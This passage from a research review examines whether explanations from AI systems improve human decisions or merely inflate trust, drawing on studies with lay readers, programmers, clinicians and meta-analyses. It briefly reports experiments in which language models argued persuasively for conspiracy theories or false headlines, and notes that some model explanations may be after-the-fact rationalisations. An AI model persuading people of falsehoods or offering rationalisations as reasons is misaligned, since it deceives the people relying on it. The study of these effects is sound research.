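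The trivia labels may also not be fully reliable. The preprint's example of a true statement is that an aeroplane's black box is black, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. One mislabelled item would not overturn the result, and the effect on headlines doesn't depend on it.

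Readers did find explanations less credible when the verdict did not follow from the reasons. For example, GPT-3's explanation for why a false headline was true, which said Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", described a bus tour with a different name. Even if the tour were real, the headline would still be false. An operator can apply the same test without any outside information by asking whether a right turn would follow if everything in the explanation were true. The test can't detect the error when the reasoning is valid but relies on a false altitude reading.

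Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied whole conversations instead of single paragraphs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. People were not inherently less susceptible to the model when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it, although later corrections could undo the misleading model's effect. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Such safeguards address deliberate deception but do less for an operator whose AI adviser is unintentionally wrong, because instructions can't remove mistakes that the model doesn't detect.

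### Trust and agreement in code review

Software developers already use language models to review one another's code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people with programming experience nine proposed changes to a public collection of Python programs. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Each participant reviewed three changes with only the recommendation, three with written feedback as well, and three with the feedback plus detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

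| Average | Recommendation only | With feedback | With feedback and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Trust differed significantly between the three versions (F(2,66) = 8.25, p = 0.0006). People reported the most trust in the fullest version, and in pairwise comparisons only that version differed significantly from the bare recommendation. Agreement also differed, but it was not highest for the fullest version, and the clear difference was between feedback and the bare recommendation.

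Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations encouraged scrutiny, and that the extra disagreement with the AI may reflect better calibrated trust. Their experiment gives little support to the claim about trust. The AI's recommendation always matched what the project's maintainers had actually decided, so by that standard every disagreement was a mistake. Participants made 23 such mistakes in 102 decisions with the detailed explanations and 11 with feedback alone. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but better calibrated trust should have led to fewer mistakes. Because the AI never gave bad advice, the study can't show whether scrutiny would have helped participants catch it.

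The reading times suggest that people didn't read most of the detailed explanations. Feedback and explanations together averaged 793 words per change, which takes over three minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. Participants spent less than that on the whole task, including the code, and hardly longer than when they had no explanation. Much of the extra trust may therefore have come from seeing that a detailed explanation was available.

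A few participants did use the reasoning to question the AI. One noticed that the argument seemed plausible but the recommendation contradicted it, and rejected the recommendation. The contradiction was real evidence of a problem in the text, even though the recommendation matched the maintainers' decision. The model had written its feedback before the recommendation, but it wrote the detailed explanations afterwards, in response to a second prompt. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may be rationalisations.

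The sample was small and about half the participants had developer jobs. A programming error also made some code changes appear more often with one version than another, so differences between the changes may have affected the results.

### Results that rest on older models

Most of these experiments predate the current generation of language models. The table's last column covers only features that helped readers reject or doubt wrong answers.

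| Experiment | Source of the explanations | Raised confidence, trust or belief | Helped readers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | GPT-3 | Reasons for false verdicts | Visible gaps in logic |
| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o mini | Longer text, stated certainty | Stated certainty that matched internal confidence (simulated) |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | Explanations and sources | Sources, contradictions |
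| Warren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | No difference between explanations | Not testable, as everyone had the evidence |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Detailed explanations | Not tested, as the AI gave no wrong advice |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but some of the results don't depend on the model. Readers tend to trust longer text more, and researchers have found this tendency in other settings, including peer review. Better writing by models is no reason to expect it to disappear. The figures for calibration and for how often explanations contradict themselves apply to particular models, so they may already be out of date.

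As language models improve, some of the cues that helped readers notice wrong answers could also weaken. A model that compares 213 million with 430 million correctly will not claim that Brazil has two thirds of the continent's people, so both the wrong answer and the contradiction that exposed it disappear. The wrong answers that remain will more often come with consistent, well-written reasons. Readers would then have to rely more on sources and on their own instruments, while long runs of correct answers would make checking seem less worthwhile.

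Many newer assistants also ask the user questions before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested the effect of these questions on 180 people making everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Each person received three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement. People who had first answered two questions about their preferences felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time on the responses and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect. Similarly, an operator whose AI adviser asks whether they would rather save fuel or time could become less likely to check the recommended heading for traffic.

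## Experiments with doctors

Lay participants often knew too little to correct an AI system's mistakes. Doctors can check the system's reasons against years of training, so they should be harder to mislead. Medicine also has the most experiments on trained professionals, although most use images or written cases rather than patients.

### Diagnosing melanoma

Melanoma is a skin cancer that can look much like a nevus, a harmless mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built an AI system that looks for features dermatologists already use, such as black dots near the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation names the features it found and outlines them.

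In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed the same images three times, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they diagnosed correctly. The confidence and trust scores in the table combine the paper's separate averages for certain and uncertain AI predictions.

| Average | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
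|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Adding explanations brought a small further rise that was not significant (p = 0.34), but confidence and trust rose significantly. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often, including when it was wrong, though the increase for wrong diagnoses could be due to chance.

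Chanda and colleagues reported that confidence rose by 12 per cent and trust by 18 per cent, but the average scores rose by only about 3.5 per cent. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which exaggerate gains. If one score doubles from 4 to 8 and another halves from 8 to 4, the changes are +100 and −50 per cent, which average +25 per cent even though the mean score has not changed.

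Some of the rise in confidence may not be due to the explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that the explanations always came last, when clinicians were looking at each lesion for the third time, and a third look might by itself make people more confident.

Clinicians' trust in the AI depended far more on whether they agreed with its diagnosis than on whether it gave an explanation. Trust averaged 7.6 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed, a gap about twelve times as large as the difference between having and not having an explanation. When they agreed, they trusted the AI slightly more if it named the same features they had picked (a correlation of 0.09). Two clinicians who looked at the same image overlapped in their chosen features about as little as a clinician and the AI did.

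A follow-up by the same group gave a better result for accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis and then with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The AI was more accurate than in the first study and showed only the explanation with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier version also showed doubtful ones. The dermatologists again saw the explanations when viewing the images for a second time, although the researchers argue that doctors rarely remember such images.

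The eye-tracking suggests that dermatologists did not simply accept the AI's output. With explanations, their eyes paused 22.7 times per image when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 times when they agreed. Some of this difference probably comes from difficult images, which lead to both more disagreement and longer looking. When the AI was wrong, adding explanations did not significantly change how often their eyes paused, so there is no sign that explanations drew attention to the AI's mistakes.

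*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction. It rose to 88.5 per cent when they also saw maps of the image areas that had influenced the AI, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

### A biased model and bad prescriptions

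Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each saw some cases with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also got heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how much the models changed that figure, in percentage points.

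| | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost with the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). At the top of that range, clinicians would still have done about four points worse than with no AI.

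These heat maps contained the evidence clinicians needed. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood that could have discounted the prediction. But a coloured patch over a bone doesn't make it clear that the model is responding to the patient's age, and Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it. The one-line, plainly worded reasons in Wright and colleagues' convoy task worked much better.

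Treatment choice is harder to score than diagnosis, because several drugs may be reasonable. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Clinicians chose alone in five scenarios and with a simulated AI recommendation in twelve. The recommendation was wrong in four of those twelve.

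| Average score | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo ("based on patients' ICD-9 codes") | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 on their own. Their score fell significantly below this when a wrong recommendation came with facts from the patient's history, an explanation that Jacobs and colleagues describe as limited but easy to interpret. Most of the drop seems to have come from the advice, since wrong advice without an explanation lowered the score to 0.298, which was not significantly different from the score with one.

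The clinicians' confidence did not reflect these mistakes. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.67 when they chose alone, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice, and no type of explanation changed it significantly. Good advice did not help much either. The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 alone, but clinicians using it scored 0.356, about the same as without it. Each recommendation was presented as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn which source to trust.

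Explanations built from examples have done better. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) chose examples to teach medical experts how an AI diagnoses pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from images. The experts could predict the AI's diagnoses, and they were more likely to certify it for cases it got right than for cases it got wrong. Explanations should produce this kind of selective trust. It may help that doctors already learn to read images by comparing cases.

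*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) shows that doctors' wish for explanations is a poor indicator of their ability to use them. In a survey of 33 physicians, 88 per cent agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But across all the types of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

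### Reasoning and sources from language models

Language models can generate explanations in the terms doctors use with one another. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. They all diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

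| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first choice correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Correct diagnoses accepted | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Acceptance varied within these ranges depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the group given step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without AI. It also did 7.2 points better than the group that saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.040).

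Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. This is true compared with a list of five possible diagnoses, which was about as long as the reasoning and led radiologists to accept most of its wrong first choices. The researchers suggest that five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. But radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better than that group because they received better advice and accepted more of the correct diagnoses.

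GPT-4 was right in one more of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step. That case alone could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The reasoning version still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the model was right. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed cases in which the AI's help mattered most. The experiment gives good evidence that the list was a poor format, and weaker evidence that reasoning is better than a bare diagnosis. Radiologists in all the AI groups rated the help as about equally useful, so their ratings would not have identified the best version.

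Citations let doctors check an AI's answer against sources outside the model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with links to its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer, rated whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

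| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 | 8 of 23 |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 | 23 of 25 |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, but in only 2 of 25 when no source did. Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk. The numbers are small, and the source ratings were not assigned at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

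Physicians were still right to take the sources seriously, because CORA was correct 92.9 per cent of the time on questions where most raters saw support, against 65.8 per cent on the others. It follows that support appeared with 85 per cent of its right answers and 46 per cent of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Support is therefore useful evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than a valid route drawn through a maze, which makes it nearly certain.

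Physicians also made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They failed to adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 cases and abandoned their own correct answer for its wrong one in 17. The study's counts imply that following CORA every time would have given an accuracy of 87.5 per cent, about five points higher than they achieved. But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. A patient is worse off because of the AI when it leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, and a hospital might accept some missed improvements to avoid that.

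### Does expertise protect?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of doctors with lay people. The researchers gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians an AI system for diagnosing skin conditions. The system offered four kinds of support, which HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists as a prediction with a certainty figure, similar images, heat maps, and plain-language explanations from a language model.

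The written explanations made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the version that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, the persuasive effect weakens sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

Training is a plausible reason for the difference. A primary care physician who reads that a rash is ringworm because it has a raised, scaly border can look for the border and also knows what else causes one. Most lay people can only look for the border. But doctors differ from the public in other ways, such as how used they are to weighing second opinions, and experimenters cannot randomly assign medical training.

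More professional experience has not reliably added protection. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more from explanations, with a correlation of 0.2. The eye-tracking study measured experience in years as a dermatologist and found no such link. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for those who were not familiar at all. The extremely familiar clinicians were also more confident and less accurate.

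The physicians who used CORA were specialists answering questions in their own field, yet they often accepted a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. Clinicians shown Jabbour's biased model had medical training but no practice interpreting heat maps. Expertise seems to protect doctors best when they can check an explanation against what they know, and much less when the explanation comes in an unfamiliar form or appears to be backed by a textbook.

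When experts see the AI's suggestion also matters. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, both groups did worse when they saw a wrong suggestion first. A doctor who has already formed a diagnosis can compare the explanation with it.

### What clinical researchers measure

The pooled evidence looks more favourable than the experiments on wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 57 of which explicitly measured trust. In 28 of those 57, trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system increased. The review covers AI assistance in general, so these increases cannot all be attributed to explanations.

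Researchers usually asked clinicians whether they trusted the system. Of the 57 studies, 41 had clinicians rate their own trust and 19 used interviews or similar methods. Only 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and 6 measured whether trust matched the AI's performance. Some studies used more than one method. Others may have recorded reliance without calling it trust, but these figures cannot establish how often the higher trust was deserved. Eleven studies found that trust aligned with the AI's competence, while ten described overreliance or other harmful effects, including clinicians who lost trust in a reliable system after seeing it fail.

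Explanations and displays of uncertainty appeared in 53 of the 140 studies. Strong and colleagues count 38 studies in which they made the AI easier to interpret and improved accuracy, and 22 in which some formats increased mental effort or led to overreliance. These counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies are in both groups.

The studies vary as much in quality as in results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it covers, or 15.7 per cent, at low risk of bias. One of the eight tested people without medical expertise, and another only surveyed clinicians. Reviewers also disagree about what should count as evidence. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) selected 82 user studies for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and excluded any with a simulated AI. This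 rules out designs like the antidepressant experiment, although simulation is often the only practical way to control when the advice is wrong.

Clinical researchers have also paid little attention to the sense of agency. *How to Explain in XAI?*, a 2025 research plan by Fregosi, proposes to measure it in at least 50 clinicians and medical students. In some cases, participants will see one recommendation with a persuasive explanation. In others, they will choose between two opposing diagnoses, each with its own argument. Fregosi expects the opposing arguments to give participants a stronger sense of agency but the single recommendation to produce more correct diagnoses. If so, hospitals would have to weigh doctors' sense of agency against diagnostic accuracy.

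### The "false hope" argument

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that expecting current methods to explain decisions about individual patients is "a false hope". They thought these explanations were unlikely to create justified trust or expose bias in patient care. They recommended rigorously testing a model's performance on data from where it was developed and from elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

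A heat map shows which area of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that area. Suppose it highlights the lower left of a skin lesion. A dermatologist examines that area, finds an irregular patch of pigment and assumes that the model reacted to it. The model may instead have reacted to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. Counting the assumed reason as support for the diagnosis is a form of confirmation bias.

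In their 2024 paper, Chanda and colleagues reply that validation is important but that explanations can close this gap by naming the feature as well as showing where it is. Their system does this, and the features it names are part of the decision because it diagnoses melanoma by counting the features it has detected. This answers the objection about heat maps but does not show that doctors benefit. The same paper found no significant gain in accuracy, and the follow-up found a small one. A system can also detect a feature from the wrong pixels and still name it correctly.

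Another reply is that doctors cannot learn from validation, or from certification, which diagnoses to accept. The explanations in Folke's experiment seem to have helped experts decide which ones to accept. Ghassemi also co-wrote Xu's study, in which physicians benefited from AI assistance even when the AI was wrong. That result is more encouraging than one would expect from the 2021 argument, at least for trained users.

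Jabbour's biased model is a good test of the disagreement. Comparing its predictions with the true diagnoses separately for patients over and under 80 would have exposed the fault before any clinician used the model. With the heat maps, more than two hundred clinicians had to discover the fault themselves, one patient at a time, and most of the harm remained. Validation is the better safeguard against a fault like this.

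Validation works only if the diagnoses used for testing are correct. Malcom and Smith quote Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the study, on what happens when doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on their records may learn to associate being female with lower risk, and it will look accurate when tested on other records with the same missed diagnoses. An explanation showing that the patient's sex lowered the score could reveal the problem. An auditor of the model would be best placed to notice it, with time to examine many such explanations and have specialists re-diagnose a sample of the women.

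## What the pooled results show

Experiments on explanations have produced conflicting results. A one-line reason helped people guiding a convoy to reject bad advice, but heat maps barely helped clinicians using a biased model, and when people judged beer reviews, adding explanations to a certainty figure gave no further benefit. The tasks and explanations differed, but chance probably contributed too, because many of the experiments were too small to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect and estimates how much it varies between them.

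### Putting results on one scale

Researchers measure performance in many ways, so a meta-analysis first converts each result to a common unit. The usual one is the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment in which people judged whether meals exceeded a certain fat content. They were right 74 per cent of the time with an AI's advice and explanations, and 68 per cent with the advice alone. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average, was about 12 percentage points. Dividing the 6-point difference by 12 gives a standardised difference of 0.5, which is medium by a common rule of thumb (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large).

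The next step is to average the studies, giving more weight to the precise ones, which are usually the larger ones:

pooled effect = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …), where w = 1 ÷ (v + τ²)

Here g is a study's standardised difference, v is the variance due to its limited sample, and τ² is the variance of the true effect across studies. Suppose g is 0.30 in a small study with v = 0.04 and 0.05 in a larger one with v = 0.01. If the true effect is the same everywhere, τ² is 0, the weights are 25 and 100, and the pooled effect is 0.10. If τ² is 0.02, the weights are about 17 and 33, and the pooled effect is 0.13. The small study has a larger share of the weight in the second case because it adds evidence from a different setting, which a larger sample in the other study could not provide.

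The true effect almost certainly differs between tasks such as judging fat content and deciding bail, so the performance analyses below all allow it to vary. Their pooled figures are averages over many tasks and kinds of explanation, and may not describe any one of them well.

### The link with trust

Across the 90 studies they pooled, Atf and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance that explainability and trust have in common, which here is 4 per cent. If both followed a bell curve, about 56 per cent of people with an above-average score for explainability would also have above-average trust, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link.

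Atf and Lewis call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract and weak in the text. Weak seems fairer, since researchers commonly treat 0.1 as small and 0.3 as medium. The individual studies also differ widely, so the average is a poor guide to a particular display's effect. The figure is probably also less exact than it looks, because a third of the studies used qualitative methods, which do not naturally yield a correlation.

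The correlation does not show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may judge its explanations generously, and people may rate a good system highly on both explainability and trust. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, users who considered their AI more explainable also felt they understood it better, and those who felt they understood it better trusted it more. But all the answers came from one questionnaire and cannot establish what caused what, a limitation noted in the paper. Trust was also more closely linked to how accurate users thought the AI was than to how well they felt they understood it.

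### The gain in correct decisions

The evidence on performance is better because the analysts used experiments with separate groups. Schemmer and colleagues could include only nine articles. Haag later included 27, which contained 33 studies. The table shows standardised differences with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| AI with explanations compared with | 2022 analysis, 9 articles | 2026 analysis, 27 articles |
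|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI without explanations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's advice, and explanations add very little. Standard deviations of around 10 percentage points are common in these experiments, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is about one extra correct decision per hundred. The two estimates of this gain are almost the same, but Haag's larger sample (7,706 participants versus 999) was enough to distinguish it from zero.

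The pooled estimate of 0.09 may still be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants dropped from the analysis and selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the four studies at high risk and 0.11 in the twelve that raised some concerns. In the 17 at low risk it was 0.05 and not significant (−0.04 to 0.14). That interval includes the pooled estimate, but the low-risk studies give no good evidence of any gain. Leaving out the four high-risk studies lowers the pooled estimate to 0.07 and makes it non-significant too.

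Even a real gain of one percentage point would not show that explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes. If there are two options and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy rises by about one percentage point when people accept both correct and incorrect advice 1.7 percentage points more often. Explanations could therefore produce the pooled result by making people slightly more likely to accept advice, without helping them judge whether it is correct.

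The kind of explanation made no reliable difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples (interval −0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the gain for feature attributions differed significantly from zero, but the other two intervals are wide and the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. These results therefore give designers little reason to prefer feature attributions. Haag suggests that what matters is how well an explanation fits the task. A counterfactual may suit someone exploring what would change an outcome but only slow down someone who must classify a case quickly.

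It is less clear than that suggestion implies how much the effect depends on the task. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average hardly changed (0.10), but the share of variation between results that chance could not explain fell from 50 to 15 per cent. Removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but most experiments do seem to have found a similar small gain. In their smaller sample, Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The results ranged from −0.55, when people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, to 1.36 in a very small experiment on insulin doses.

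The comparison also depends on what counts as an explanation. In Haag's analysis, "AI without explanations" sometimes included a certainty figure, whereas Schemmer and colleagues counted such figures as explanations. Bansal and colleagues found that people with a certainty figure already did better than the AI alone, which left less room for reasons to improve their results. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as the clinicians in the melanoma studies did.

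Counting favourable studies instead of averaging their effects can make explanations look better than they are. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explainable AI improved clinicians' diagnostic performance or decisions in 23 of 34 studies. One of its examples is the experiment with neurosurgeons, in which explanations added less than one percentage point to a six-point gain and the AI's prediction accounted for the rest. The review also reports that clinicians' trust or confidence increased in 24 of 33 assessments.

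Pooled research on automation displays shows a more favourable average effect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found a large gain in accuracy from transparency, a medium gain in speed, and better situation awareness. These displays often show the raw data behind the advice, so operators can check the advice against the data. But Rajabiyazdi pooled ten transparency studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average, so the large effect may depend on which studies an analyst selects.

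Two experiments from 2026 are too recent to be included in any of these analyses, and their results fall on either side of the small average. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, accuracy was 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent once participants had also seen an explanation, even though their confidence had risen during the task.

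### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (effect size 0.64), although this figure may be inflated, because there were signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped. The combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (effect size −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

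The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell well short of the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that Cabrera and colleagues gave to similar participants, using AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
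|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People classifying birds could recognise a wrong answer, but people reading hotel reviews mostly could not.

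Neither explanations of the AI's advice nor statements of its certainty made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to give both topics less attention and instead study how to divide work between people and AI. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the studies varied enormously and an average over all explanations would hide a benefit from the minority that let people check the answer. The finding is still a reason not to add explanations to a system on the assumption that they must help.

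For many operators, the comparison with people working alone matters more, because law or safety rules require a human in charge even where the AI would do better by itself. As AI systems improve, though, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where human involvement lowered accuracy and an explanation would have to make up for that loss.

### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same 370 results and split them by whether participants learned the right answers as they went along. Each figure below compares people working with AI against the better of the two alone. The brackets give 95 per cent credible intervals, which contain the true average with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model is right.

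| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

In studies with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two working alone. In studies with both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than the better one alone, but the interval includes zero. The difference between these two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

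This pattern is to be expected, because an explanation helps an operator judge advice only if it looks different when the advice is wrong, and the operator needs feedback to learn what that difference is. An operator who learns that advice citing old weather reports usually turns out badly can start to reject it. Without feedback, the operator can only judge how plausible the explanation seems. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

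However, this comparison is between different studies, and only ten of the 74 papers provided feedback. The supplement to Berger and colleagues' preprint indicates that just four of those ten also tested explanations, so the figure of 0.30 is based on 24 results from at most four papers. One of the four is by Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. This makes it easier for people working with the AI to outperform either alone, and their participants did so even without explanations. The positive average may therefore be due as much to the choice of tasks as to feedback.

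Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by adjusting for twelve study characteristics, one at a time, and the estimated effect of feedback stayed positive each time. That is somewhat reassuring, but with so few papers, no adjustment can reliably separate feedback from the other differences between them. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that explanations will help, since the reoffending experiment, in which explanations did the most harm in the 2022 analysis, is another of the four with feedback.

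A causal test would randomly assign both explanations and feedback. Ahn and colleagues did roughly this, and neither improved people's accuracy much. This is a reason for designers not to expect a benefit of 0.60 from adding feedback, although it is not conclusive, because feedback can only teach people to use an explanation that contains a useful signal. All 370 results also come from laboratory or online studies. At work, operators often never learn which decisions were right, but employers could provide some feedback in training by replaying past cases with known outcomes.

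### More trust than improvement

Explainability has a modest link with trust, while explanations improve decisions hardly at all. To compare the two, a correlation r can be expressed as a standardised difference between two equal groups:

standardised difference = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

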